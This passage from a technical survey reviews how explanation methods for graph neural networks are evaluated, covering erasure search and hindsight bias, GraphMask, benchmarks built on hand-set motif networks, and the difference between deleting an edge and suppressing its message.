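The average gradient from an empty graph, which is integrated gradients without the final multiplication, did worse than the plain edge gradient in every column and had the highest error on BA-Shapes. Wang and colleagues think an empty graph is too unlike real graphs to be a sensible starting point. Their method had the lowest error in both Cora columns, but it minimises the squared error that the test measures.

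They also explained networks saved at different stages of training. GNNExplainer with graded weights and PGExplainer appeared to find the relevant edges even when the network performed badly. Like the image attributions that barely changed when researchers randomised a model's weights, these explanations may reflect the structure of the input more than anything the network had learned.

A more basic check is whether a method beats picking edges at random. He and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Agarwal and colleagues found existing methods struggled to do so on some datasets. Agarwal and others then built GraphXAI, a library of datasets and tests with a generator for synthetic graphs with known explanations. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which introduces the library, concludes that the field needs new methods and more thorough evaluation.

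The most recent comparison with random edges covers gradients only. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, tested eight kinds of graph model on eight node-labelling datasets. For each node, they masked the 10 per cent of edges within two steps that had the highest gradient saliency. They then calculated GraphFramEx's characterisation score, the harmonic mean of fidelity-plus and 1 − fidelity-minus, and subtracted the score for the same share of random edges.

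For example, a fidelity-plus of 0.4 and a fidelity-minus of 0.2 give a harmonic mean of 0.53. If random edges scored 0.17, the lift would be 0.36, or 36 on the scale that Guo and colleagues use. The table gives the lift for five of the models. GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE are standard networks that differ in how they combine neighbours' messages. BGRL and GraphMAE first learn from unlabelled graphs.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer (citations) | WikiCS (web pages) | Computers (products) | Photo (products) |
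|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 11.6 | 5.4 | 23.7 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| GAT | 11.3 | 3.4 | 25.8 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 30.2 | 12.0 | 51.8 | 25.7 | 24.8 |
| BGRL | 14.2 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 17.0 |
| GraphMAE | 12.8 | 6.6 | 25.4 | 9.1 | 10.6 |

Every lift in the table is positive, so gradient saliency carried information about which edges mattered, but the amount varied widely between models. Averaged over all eight datasets, the lift was 31.3 for GFT, a large pretrained graph model, 27.2 for GraphSAGE, and 14.0 or less for five of the eight models. On Citeseer, GCN's lift of 5.4 had a standard deviation of 5.7 across five training runs, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

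The lift can be small even when the gradient ranks the edges well. If a model labels a paper mainly from the paper's own text, removing any of its citations will change little, and even a perfect ranking of the edges would barely beat a random one. Guo and colleagues did not run GNNExplainer, PGExplainer or SubgraphX on the same models, which would have shown whether a search could find more influential edges than the gradient did.

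## A graph task on which exhaustive erasure misleads

Most graphs have too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX approximate the search. On smaller graphs a program can try every subgraph, so researchers can check whether an exhaustive search gives a correct explanation. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) reports such a check on a counting task, in which the exhaustive search found only a sixth of the edges that mattered.

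The tested method, erasure search, looks for the largest set of inputs that it can remove together without changing the prediction. The remaining inputs are the explanation.

### Counting coloured edges

Each graph in the task is a star, with 6 to 12 outer nodes joined to one central node by coloured edges. A query names two colours, and the network has to predict whether edges of the first colour outnumber edges of the second. In a single round of message passing, the central node sums the messages from all the outer nodes, and a small classifier then outputs the answer.

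The trained network answered every example correctly, so it must have counted the edges of both queried colours. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore treat all of those edges as the correct explanation.

Suppose a star has four black edges, two blue and two grey, and the query asks whether black outnumbers blue. The simplest network would subtract the number of blue edges from the number of black ones and answer "yes" if the result is positive, as it is here (4 − 2 = 2). Removing all eight edges gives 0 and changes the answer to "no", but keeping one black edge gives 1 and preserves the "yes". Erasure search therefore removes seven edges and returns any one of the four black edges.

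With two black edges and four blue ones, the answer is "no", and it stays "no" when every edge is removed. The search therefore returns an empty explanation, even though the network counted six edges.

The problem comes from removing edges together. The subtraction is linear, so gradient-times-input and occlusion agree on the first star and give a non-zero score to every edge that counts:

| Method | Each black edge | Each blue edge | Each grey edge |
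|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Erasure search | one kept, three removed | removed | removed |

Occlusion succeeds here only if it measures the difference between the counts. If it recorded only the "yes" or "no" answer, every edge would score 0, because removing any one edge leaves black ahead.

Deletion tests detect the error only some of the time. Keeping only the one black edge preserves the answer, so this explanation gets a perfect fidelity-minus when the metric is based on the predicted class. Removing that edge leaves three black edges and two blue, which doesn't change the answer, so its fidelity-plus is 0, while the correct set of six edges scores 1. But when the original answer is "no", removing all six relevant edges still gives "no", so the correct explanation also gets a fidelity-plus of 0.

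### Hindsight bias

Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias. The search starts from the final prediction and finds a small input that would also have produced it. The network didn't have that prediction while it was processing the edges, so the edges that are enough to produce it may not be the ones the network used.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) found the same bias in text models in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* When a network's task was to detect whether a sequence contained more 8s than 1s, erasure search kept a single 8. They also gave a BERT model a passage about both Super Bowl teams and asked where the Broncos had practised for the game. From the question and passage, exact search kept essentially just the answer. A model given only the answer can return little else, so this result doesn't show that it didn't use the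 question when given the full text.

### How GraphMask chooses edges

GraphMask, the alternative that Schlichtkrull and colleagues propose, also removes edges, but a small trained network called a gate predictor decides which ones. It works as follows:

1. Run the original network on a graph. For every edge in every layer, store the message and the vectors of the two nodes that the edge joins.
2. Feed these to the gate predictor, which outputs a gate z for that edge in that layer. A gate of 1 keeps the message, and 0 drops it.
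3. Replace the message with z × message + (1 − z) × b, where b is a replacement message learned for the layer.
4. Run the original network on the new messages and measure how far its output has moved.
5. Adjust the gate predictor and the replacement messages to close as many gates as possible while keeping the output within a tolerance β. Repeat this over many training graphs, leaving the original network unchanged.
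6. To explain a new graph, compute its gates with the trained predictor and keep the edges whose gates are open.

Added up over the training graphs, the quantity to minimise is

(number of gates above zero) + λ × (change in output − β)

Training raises λ when the output changes by more than β and lowers it when the output changes by less. The penalty for disturbing the prediction therefore changes during training, whereas GNNExplainer uses fixed penalties. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that a β of 0.03 worked well on all their tasks.

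The number of open gates changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. As in PGExplainer, random noise makes training possible, but GraphMask's gates can also reach exactly 0. In GNNExplainer, an edge with a low weight can still pass some information to the rest of the network. To get exact zeros, GraphMask draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly beyond both ends, and clips the result. If the stretched range is −0.2 to 1.2, 0.1 becomes −0.06 and is clipped to 0, while 0.9 becomes 1.06 and is clipped to 1.

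The replacement message is there because a network trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most of the neighbours' messages disappear. A dropped edge's own message was therefore unnecessary, but the network may still need some message in its place.

On the star graphs, the gate predictor's inputs include the query and the edge's colour but nothing about the other edges, so they don't determine which queried colour has more edges. If the predictor always dropped blue edges, the network would answer wrongly whenever blue was the more common queried colour. The safe rule across the training graphs is therefore to keep edges of both queried colours and drop the rest.

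### Results on the star graphs

In the table, precision is the share of kept edges that are relevant, recall is the share of relevant edges that the method keeps, and F1 combines the two. The information bottleneck is a method from image models that replaces unimportant signals with random noise.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
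| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, trained across examples | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The two versions of GraphMask use the same kind of gates and the same objective, but one chooses the gates separately for each graph. The difference between 41.2 and 99.4 is good evidence that fitting to single examples causes the hindsight bias. But training across examples is not enough by itself. The information bottleneck also used a predictor trained on many graphs, with the same inputs as GraphMask's, and reached only 52.6.

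On a similar task with red and blue neighbours, He and colleagues found that GNNExplainer kept the neighbours that supported the prediction and dropped those that opposed it. On the task here, it also dropped most of the supporting edges, probably because its size penalty outweighed the small gain in confidence from keeping them.

Integrated gradients may have ranked the edges better than its F1 suggests. Schlichtkrull and colleagues took the absolute value of each score and used one cut-off for all graphs, but the scores varied greatly with the number of edges, so no single cut-off worked for every graph. They didn't test gradient-times-input or occlusion. Both would have found every relevant edge if the trained network computed the simple difference in the example.

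On the digit task, De Cao and colleagues compared each method's scores with an ideal that gives equal credit to every counted digit. They measured the scores one layer above the input, where a plot had confirmed that the network separates the queried digits from the rest. The distance from the ideal was 0.27 for both exact erasure and integrated gradients, and 0.00 for DiffMask, the text version of GraphMask. Uneven scores are penalised on this test, whereas on the star-graph test they only have to pass a cut-off.

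DiffMask's explanation also depended on which layer its gate predictor read. It kept every digit when the predictor read the input embeddings, but only the 8s and 1s when it read the next layer. This is because a digit's input embedding contains nothing about the query. A trained mask therefore shows which inputs can be removed given the information available at the layer the researcher chose.

### A minimal set and a full set

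The star task favours GraphMask, because the correct explanation consists of every edge that enters the count. Erasure search instead finds the smallest part of the input that would be enough for the same prediction. This can be useful. For example, if a question-answering model returns the right answer without the question, its developer learns something about how it handles incomplete input. But it is a mistake to present the minimal set as a description of what the network used on the full input.

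In the star with four black edges and two blue ones, keeping one black edge is enough to preserve the answer, removing two black edges would change it, and six edges contributed to it. One is enough only because removing the others leaves nothing in their place. If the other seven edges could have any colour, one black edge would not guarantee the answer.

GraphMask's attribution is also incomplete, since it keeps both black and blue edges without showing that the blue ones counted against the prediction. Gradient-times-input shows this by the sign of its scores.

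### Question answering and semantic roles

Schlichtkrull and colleagues then applied GraphMask to three language models that contain graph networks. One answers questions by combining facts from several documents. The other two use the grammatical structure of a sentence to label semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom. One of these two combines an LSTM with a graph layer, and the other uses only graph layers. GraphMask dropped 73 per cent of the edges in the question-answering model, 96 per cent in the role-labelling model with an LSTM and 84 per cent in the one without.

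| Edges kept | Question answering, accuracy | Roles with LSTM, F1 | Roles without LSTM, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.0 | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| GraphMask's selection | 58.6 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| Random three-quarters of the selection | 55.2 | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| Random half of the selection | 52.8 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| Random quarter of the selection | 47.7 | 68.9 | 58.9 |
| None | 45.2 | 63.8 | 56.5 |

GraphMask's selection is clearly better than chance. A random 27 per cent of all the edges in the question-answering model would include about a quarter of that selection, so accuracy would probably be near 48. But preserving performance doesn't rule out hindsight bias, because erasure search preserves predictions too.

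Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the layers of the question-answering model. Removing all edges from the bottom layer lowered accuracy from 59.0 to 33.1, while removing them from the top layer lowered it only to 52.0. GraphMask placed 51.6 per cent of its kept edges in the bottom layer, but the version fitted to each example placed just 0.4 per cent there. GNNExplainer gave that layer 4.3 per cent of its total attribution, and integrated gradients gave it 11.3 per cent. When the researchers inspected GNNExplainer's output, they found it had mostly kept top-layer edges that pointed to the predicted answer, much as erasure search keeps the answer in a text.

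This evidence is weaker than it looks, because closing every gate in all three layers left an accuracy of 45.2, higher than the 33.1 left by removing the bottom layer alone. The difference probably arises because closed gates replace messages with learned ones, while the layer test may have removed messages outright. If so, part of the drop to 33.1 came from giving the network unfamiliar input.

GraphMask revealed some uses of edges that a simpler test had missed. In the question-answering model, coreference edges link mentions of the same thing, such as a name and a later "she". Earlier tests removed all of these edges and found little effect. GraphMask kept some of them, and only 2.3 per cent of the ones it kept joined mentions that matched word for word, compared with 32.4 per cent of coreference edges overall. The model apparently uses coreference mainly when word matching fails.

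The model also sends evidence to answers it doesn't choose. The kept edges connected the query to the chosen answer in 72.1 per cent of cases and to the average candidate in 69.2 per cent. An explanation that keeps only the evidence for the chosen answer would leave out the comparison with other candidates, just as one that keeps only the black edge leaves out the blue ones.

In the semantic-role models, subject and object links mattered most for verbs, and noun-modifier links for nouns. These networks multiply each message by a built-in gate, but a low gate does not mean that the message is unnecessary. Dropping the 42 per cent of edges with the lowest gates reduced F1 by 16.1 per cent.

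### Later tests of trained masks

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes how a trained mask can encode the class label in its choice of inputs. Some methods train the mask predictor together with a new classifier that receives only the selected inputs. One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0 per cent accuracy from a single pixel. The mask predictor had itself classified the digit and encoded the result in the position of the pixel it selected.

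GraphMask is less exposed to this problem because the original network stays fixed and can't learn such a code. But it trains the replacement messages along with the gates, which might still allow one. Jethani and colleagues' main objection to masks on a fixed network is that masked inputs can be out-of-distribution. The replacement messages may reduce this second problem, but they aren't guaranteed to remove it.

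Predictors trained across examples can also be wrong about a particular example. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) proposes detecting such cases and using more computation on them.

The most direct later test, a 2026 comparison by Nerini and colleagues on two-layer graph networks, is unfavourable to GraphMask. The table gives their pertinence scores for edges, which are measured against random deletion. Higher scores are better.

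| Task | GraphMask | GNNExplainer | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Predicting a number for nodes | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Classifying edges | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Predicting a number for edges | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

They advise against GraphMask and recommend gradient-times-input as the default. A score below 0.5 isn't necessarily worse than random, because the measure counts ties as failures, but the gap to gradient-times-input is large on every task.

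The comparison probably didn't use the version of GraphMask that did well on the star graphs. Nerini and colleagues built their software on PyTorch Geometric, a library for graph networks. The library's GraphMask code, *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer*, trains new gates for every prediction it explains, as did the version that scored 41.2. It also resets λ at every training step, so the penalty can't build up when the output moves too far. Nerini and colleagues don't say whether they used this code, but their GraphMask took 3 to 12 seconds per explanation and gave different results on repeated runs, both of which would be odd for a predictor that had already been trained.

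Even the version of GraphMask trained across examples might do badly on this test, because its scores have no sign and so don't separate edges that support the answer from edges that count against it. In the star with four black edges and two blue ones, gradient-times-input ranks the black edges first, and deleting two of them changes the answer. GraphMask gives all six edges the same score, so the test may delete a blue edge first, which strengthens the network's "yes".

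## Graph networks whose decision rule is known

On the star graphs, Schlichtkrull and colleagues inferred from the network's perfect accuracy that it counted edges of both queried colours. Most graph benchmarks rely on the same kind of inference, often on weaker evidence. Researchers can avoid uncertainty about a network's rule by setting its weights by hand. On hand-built networks for molecules, integrated gradients nearly always ranked the right atoms first, while gradient-times-input succeeded or failed depending on the network's last operation.

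### Trained networks with computable answers

*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of tasks for which a program can compute the right explanation. In four tasks, the model predicts whether a molecule contains certain chemical groups, such as a benzene ring, or a fluoride and a carbonyl group together, and the right explanation is the atoms in those groups. In the other tasks, the model predicts a measure of solubility computed from known weights for each type of atom, or labels nodes in synthetic graphs that contain planted motifs.

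They judged attribution methods on four properties:

- **Accuracy:** how well the scores separate the atoms in the group from the rest.
- **Consistency:** how little the accuracy varies between networks that all perform well.
- **Stability:** how little the accuracy changes after small edits to a molecule that leave the group and the prediction intact.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the accuracy falls when the network itself gets worse, which is narrower than the usual meaning of the word.

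For the classification tasks, the measure of accuracy was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Class activation mapping (CAM) works on networks that add up the final vectors of all nodes and apply a linear output layer to the total. It scores each node by that node's own term in the total, which amounts to gradient-times-input at the last layer. In the earlier row of nodes A–B–C, the numbers were 1, 0 and 4 at the start and 6, 10 and 9 after two rounds. If the network outputs the sum of the final numbers, 25, CAM divides it into 6, 10 and 9, according to where the information ended up. Gradient-times-input at the input divides it into 5, 0 and 20, according to where the information came from.

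CAM and integrated gradients were the most accurate methods across tasks and types of network, and their accuracy varied least. Gradient-times-input did less well. In one test of faithfulness, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the training labels to make the networks worse. On the benzene task with a GCN, a standard graph network, CAM's accuracy fell with the network's performance, but the accuracy of gradient-times-input did not follow it closely. The researchers recommend CAM with a GCN, and integrated gradients for networks where CAM does not work.

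Integrated gradients had an advantage here that it would lack on most networks, because the researchers trained these networks to treat its baseline as neutral. The baseline was a graph with every atom and bond marked "unspecified", and they added such graphs to the training data with random labels.

### Why a mismatch may be the network's doing

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, object that a trained network may not use the motif that a benchmark's designers had in mind. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the problems they see in comparing explanations with that motif. A network may predict one class by default, using a bias term and nothing in the input. A graph may contain more evidence than the network needs, so a full explanation would include parts that the network ignored. A network may also have learned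 the task badly. Conversely, a method that simply returns a node's nearest neighbours can score well without revealing anything about the network.

*DT+GNN* (2022) gives an example of the bias problem in a graph network built from decision trees, whose rules people can read. On a task of distinguishing graphs that contain a house-shaped motif from graphs that contain a cycle, the network learned to recognize only the house and labelled every other graph as a cycle. A benchmark whose correct explanation is the cycle would mark a faithful attribution wrong.

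The molecule tasks are partly protected against shortcuts. For fluoride and carbonyl, the dataset has equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only fluoride, only carbonyl, and neither. A network that detected only fluoride would classify three-quarters of the molecules correctly, whereas the networks used to measure accuracy all scored above 95 per cent. But a network could still recognise a group from some of its atoms, and the benchmark's correct attribution would then include atoms that the network did not use.

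Faber and colleagues proposed three synthetic tasks to avoid these problems, including the one with red and blue neighbours on which He and colleagues later tested GNNExplainer. Networks still have to learn these tasks from data, so some doubt remains about which rules the networks use.

### Fourteen networks with hand-set weights

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, remove the doubt by setting the weights of 14 graph networks by hand instead of training them, each to detect one chemical motif. Monti and colleagues (2024) and Nerini and colleagues (2025) had already used hard-coded classifiers, but only to label nodes in synthetic graphs.

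Every atom except hydrogen is a node, with features that mark its element and the number of hydrogens attached to it. The features of an edge mark the type of bond. The message from one atom to another is a product:

message = ReLU(sender match) × ReLU(receiver match) × ReLU(bond match)

Each factor is positive only if the sender, receiver or bond has the features that the weights select. One zero factor makes the whole message zero, so the product acts as a logical AND. To test for at least N matching neighbours, the network adds up the messages an atom receives, subtracts N − 1, and applies ReLU, which turns a negative result into 0. With N = 4, three matches give 0 and four give 1. Later layers combine these features into larger pieces of the motif, and the deepest network has seven layers.

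At the end, each atom v has a few features that must all be positive if the motif is present there. Let s(v) be their product, which is another AND. The network then needs a logical OR over atoms, because one complete motif is enough. Matuszek and colleagues built it in two ways:

max readout = largest s(v)

product readout = 1 − [ product over all atoms of ReLU(1 − s(v)) ]

In the aldehyde network, for example, the first feature marks a carbon that has exactly one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen. The second marks a carbon that has exactly one hydrogen and a single bond to another atom. In acetaldehyde, CH₃–CH=O, the middle carbon has both features, so its s is 1, while the other two atoms have an s of 0. The max readout gives 1, and the product readout gives 1 − (1 × 0 × 1) = 1. In a molecule without the motif, every s is 0 and both readouts give 0.

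In these networks, setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as removing the atom. The atom matches nothing as a sender or a receiver, so every message to or from it is zero, and none of the 14 networks has a positive bias that could activate it. Its s is therefore 0, which changes neither readout. This makes a molecule of zeros a suitable baseline for integrated gradients.

Matuszek and colleagues checked the networks on molecules from the public database PubChem. For each motif, they used up to 5 million molecules from each of three groups: molecules that contain the motif, random molecules that don't, and molecules that don't but share at least half of its local structural features. No network made an error. This is strong evidence but not a proof, and some motifs had few positive cases. For example, PubChem contained only 24 molecules with the motif that needs seven layers.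 None of the motifs contains a ring, because standard message passing cannot in general detect specific rings.

### Results by method and readout

The table gives each method's AUROC for ranking atoms, averaged over the 14 motifs, and the number of motifs for which the method ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested. Shapley sampling estimates each input feature's Shapley value from a sample of random orderings of the features.

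| Method | Mean AUROC, max readout | Mean AUROC, product readout | Perfect motifs, max | Perfect motifs, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 1 | 11 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 2 | 2 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0 | 1 |
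| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0 | 0 |

A single error among thousands of molecules rules out a perfect score. Integrated gradients with the product readout fell short of a perfect score on three motifs, but on one of them it failed on only 39 of 7,660 molecules. Shapley sampling and SubgraphX are slow, so Matuszek and colleagues ran them on at most 100 molecules per motif, which makes a perfect score easier to get. They took absolute values before adding up each atom's gradient-times-input scores, so the test does not show whether the signs were right.

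With the max readout, the gradient reaches only the atom with the largest s and the parts of the molecule used to compute that value. If a molecule contains two copies of the motif, gradient methods credit one copy, while the benchmark expects both. This probably explains why gradient-times-input had its lowest score, 0.870, on a very common motif, a carbon with one hydrogen and three other neighbours. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues accept either copy or both as correct, so they would not have counted this as an error. The small number of motifs with perfect scores under the max readout therefore depends partly on what the benchmark counts as correct.

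With the product readout, both plain gradient methods gave scores of zero on all 14 motifs because the network is saturated. Where the motif is complete, s is at least 1, so ReLU(1 − s) is 0. Its slope is also 0, since standard software sets the slope of ReLU to 0 at the kink. The zero value multiplies the terms for every other atom, so no gradient reaches them either. Integrated gradients starts from an empty molecule and passes through points where s is between 0 and 1 and the slope of ReLU is positive. The two readouts lead to the same decisions, so the drop from 0.971 to 0.500 for gradient-times-input comes entirely from how the network calculates its last step.

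The benchmark does not include occlusion, but with the product readout, occlusion's scores can be worked out from the rule. If a molecule has one copy of the motif, removing any atom in it lowers the output from 1 to 0, and removing any other atom changes nothing. Occlusion would therefore rank every motif atom above every other atom. With two separate copies, every atom would score 0, as in the earlier example with two nitro groups.

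Shapley sampling handles two copies of the motif, but its estimates are noisy, and larger motifs need more samples. With 100 samples on the motif that needs seven layers, it ranked the atoms perfectly in 3 of 22 molecules, while integrated gradients did so in all 22. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* also found that existing methods did badly on graphs with large correct explanations, although it tested trained networks.

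### Why the two search methods failed

PGExplainer predicts the importance of an edge from the final vectors of the two atoms it joins. In these networks, most atoms end with a vector of zeros, including many atoms in the motifs. PGExplainer can therefore receive the same input for an edge inside the motif and an edge outside it, and it cannot learn to distinguish them however long it trains.

PGExplainer did fairly well only on the aldehyde motif, where it learned a shortcut. It credited any edge next to a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, regardless of whether the carbon also had a single bond to another atom. Such a carbon nearly always does, so the shortcut rarely fails. One exception is the formyl anion, which it wrongly credited.

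GNNExplainer also ranked atoms no better than chance, except on the aldehyde motif. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of its settings on one molecule with a simple chlorine-containing motif, and none produced a correct explanation. Making the network's decisions less abrupt by replacing its products with minimums did not help.

The counting step may be the cause, but they did not test this. GNNExplainer starts with edge weights of about 0.5, so four matching neighbours would send a total of about 2 instead of 4. The network then subtracts 3, and ReLU turns the result of about −1 into 0 with a slope of 0, so gradient descent has no information about which edges to keep. The aldehyde network requires only one neighbour of each kind, so it subtracts nothing.

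### Molecules without the motif

Matuszek and colleagues also explained molecules that lack the motif, where a correct attribution gives every atom the same score. A method passes if no atom's score is an outlier. They count a score as an outlier if it lies outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). They left out SubgraphX because it always returns some subgraph. Of the other methods, only PGExplainer failed, on one molecule out of 140,000. That molecule contained a formyl anion.

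Any method that gives every atom a score of zero passes this test, so passing is informative only for methods that also do well on molecules with the motif. GNNExplainer passed every time but could not find 13 of the 14 motifs when they were present.

### A network that spreads the credit

Integrated gradients made most of its errors on a motif in which a nitrogen carries two ethyl groups and a longer chain. It failed to rank the atoms perfectly in 173 of 1,137 molecules. In one of them, the nitrogen also carries a methyl group, which is not part of the motif but scored higher than some of the motif's atoms.

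The network has separate calculations for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbours. On the path from the zero baseline, all features are scaled by α, and each message is a product of three of them. The count for four carbons is therefore

ReLU(4α³ − 3)

which stays at 0 until α reaches about 0.91. Above that point, a slight increase in the methyl carbon's features raises the count and, for large enough α, the network's output. Integrated gradients adds these slopes to the methyl group's score. If the methyl group is missing altogether, the network uses the calculation for three carbons and still outputs 1. If the group is only partly present, it suppresses that calculation without fully activating the other one, and the output falls to 0.

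Matuszek and colleagues call the methyl group's score unfaithful because the group isn't part of the motif and removing it doesn't change the prediction. The score is wrong as a description of the decision rule, but it reflects part of the calculation, because the network counted that carbon when given the full molecule.

The same question applies to a network they built to make integrated gradients fail. It detects aldehydes with six layers instead of one. The layers in between only pass the features along, but each requires an atom to have at least one neighbour of any kind. Every bonded atom meets this condition, so the extra layers do not change the decision. A check on a million molecules confirmed this.

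An attribution can change substantially even when the decision rule stays the same. On the original aldehyde network, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules. On the new one, it did so in only 7.6 per cent, because the redundant messages spread credit to neighbouring atoms. The mean AUROC was still 0.97, so this average doesn't show how often the ranking contains an error. PGExplainer's results also differed between two further versions of the aldehyde network. It was perfect on every molecule with one version and on 5 per cent with the other.

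Deletion tests on these networks would support the motif as the explanation, but would not rule out other sets of atoms. With the product readout, the motif atoms get the best possible scores, 1 for fidelity-plus and 0 for fidelity-minus. In a molecule with two separate copies of the motif, however, one full copy plus a single atom from the other gets the same scores, because removing those atoms breaks both copies and keeping only them leaves one copy intact.

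### Differences from ordinary networks

The 14 networks are unusual in that a message must match both atoms and the bond. To see whether the results carried over to a more conventional architecture, Matuszek and colleagues set the weights of a GINEConv network, in which an atom adds incoming messages to its own vector. The network detects whether a molecule contains both fluorine and a carbonyl group, a task based on an earlier benchmark by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues. It classified about a million molecules without an error.

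Every method that had scored well before did worse on this network. Gradient saliency had the highest mean AUROC, at 0.79. Integrated gradients, gradient-times-input and GNNExplainer all scored 0.71, SubgraphX 0.66, Shapley sampling 0.65 and PGExplainer 0.50. Gradient saliency produced the only perfect rankings, on 3 of 9,999 molecules.

Part of the reason is that the network represents oxygen by a vector of zeros. Gradient-times-input multiplies by that vector, so it gives oxygen a score of 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley sampling also give it 0, because its vector is identical to their all-zero baseline. Gradient saliency gives oxygen a nonzero score, but only because it includes gradients for the inputs that represent other elements.

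The atom next to fluorine is also a problem, because the network uses it only to receive fluorine's message and its own features add nothing to the output. Setting those features to zero would leave the message intact, but deleting the atom from the graph would delete the message too.

The test on molecules without the full pattern also becomes harder to interpret. The published weights give an output of about 0.50, just above the threshold, for a molecule with both groups, 0.32 for one with only a carbonyl group, and at most about 0.18 for one with neither. The carbonyl group therefore raises the output even when the answer is "no", and a faithful method should give it credit. Integrated gradients passed the test on only 15 per cent of such molecules, while PGExplainer passed on all of them by giving every atom a score of zero.

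Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank methods. A hand-built network can show that a failure is possible and why it happens, but not how often it occurs in trained networks. The output of most trained networks doesn't jump from 0 to 1 and then stay flat, so the null scores of gradient-times-input may be rare in practice. The near-perfect scores of integrated gradients may not carry over to trained networks either. *GInX-Eval* (2023) found that many methods, including gradient methods, did no better on trained networks than picking edges at random.

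## Two meanings of removing an edge

In the hand-built network for fluorine and carbonyl groups, setting an atom's features to zero could have a different effect from deleting the atom. Edges raise a similar problem. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two operations that are both called removing an edge. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the network recomputes everything that depends on the graph's edges, such as how many neighbours each node has. Message suppression sets the message that crosses the edge to zero and leaves those quantities unchanged. The choice between them can decide which of two attributions scores better on a deletion test.

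### A node with three neighbours

Di Mauro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a node that gives each of its three neighbours' messages a weight of 1/3. Suppose the messages are 3, 6 and 9, so the node receives 6. Removing the edges that carry the 3 and the 6 gives:

| | Weight of the remaining message | Node receives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact graph | 1/3 | 6 | – |
| Structural deletion | 1 | 9 | +3 |
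| Message suppression | 1/3 | 3 | −3 |

After structural deletion, the node has one neighbour and gives its message full weight. After message suppression, the node still divides that message by three. If the output rises with the value the node receives, the two removed edges appear to have lowered the output under structural deletion but raised it under message suppression.

The removed edges contribute nothing in either case, so the whole difference comes from the edges that remain. In the first layer of a network that adds up weighted messages,

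difference = sum over remaining edges of (new weight − old weight) × message

In the example, this is (1 − 1/3) × 9 = 6, the gap between 9 and 3. Large changes in weight don't always produce a large gap. If the remaining messages are 1 and −1 and both weights rise by 2, the changes cancel.

### When the choice makes no difference

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that both operations give the same output if every layer meets two conditions. Adding a message of zero must leave a node's total unchanged, and removing an edge must not change the weights of the other edges. GIN, a standard graph network that adds up messages with a fixed weight of 1, meets both conditions.

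GCN does not, because it divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, where a node's degree counts its neighbours and itself. If a node with three neighbours loses two of them, its degree falls from 4 to 2. The remaining neighbour's message then becomes 1.41 times as large, as long as that neighbour's own degree stays the same.

GATv2 weights messages by attention, and the weights at each node add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Deleting the edge with the largest weight raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25, while suppressing its message leaves them at 0.3 and 0.1. Deletion and suppression also give different results in networks that average messages, because a message of zero still counts in the average.

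Di Mauro and colleagues tried every possible set of removals on a small graph with untrained networks. The largest difference in the logit was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. For GraphSAGE, it was 0 when the network added up messages and 0.410 when the same network averaged them.

The word "deletion" can refer to either operation. *RACE* (Yao and Zhao, 2026) searches for the types of link, such as co-authorship or citation, whose deletion changes a network's prediction. It sets those links' entries to zero without recomputing attention, which amounts to message suppression. Skipping the recomputation should make no difference when it removes every link of one type, because the network computes attention separately for each type and adds up the results. It can matter in the next step, which restores individual links to find a smaller set whose deletion still changes the prediction.

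### Two rankings and two tests

An attribution method may also remove edges when it computes its scores. GNNExplainer's usual implementation, for example, weights each message after the network has computed degrees and attention, so it searches by message suppression. A researcher who then tests its ranking by structural deletion is using a different operation from the one that produced the ranking.

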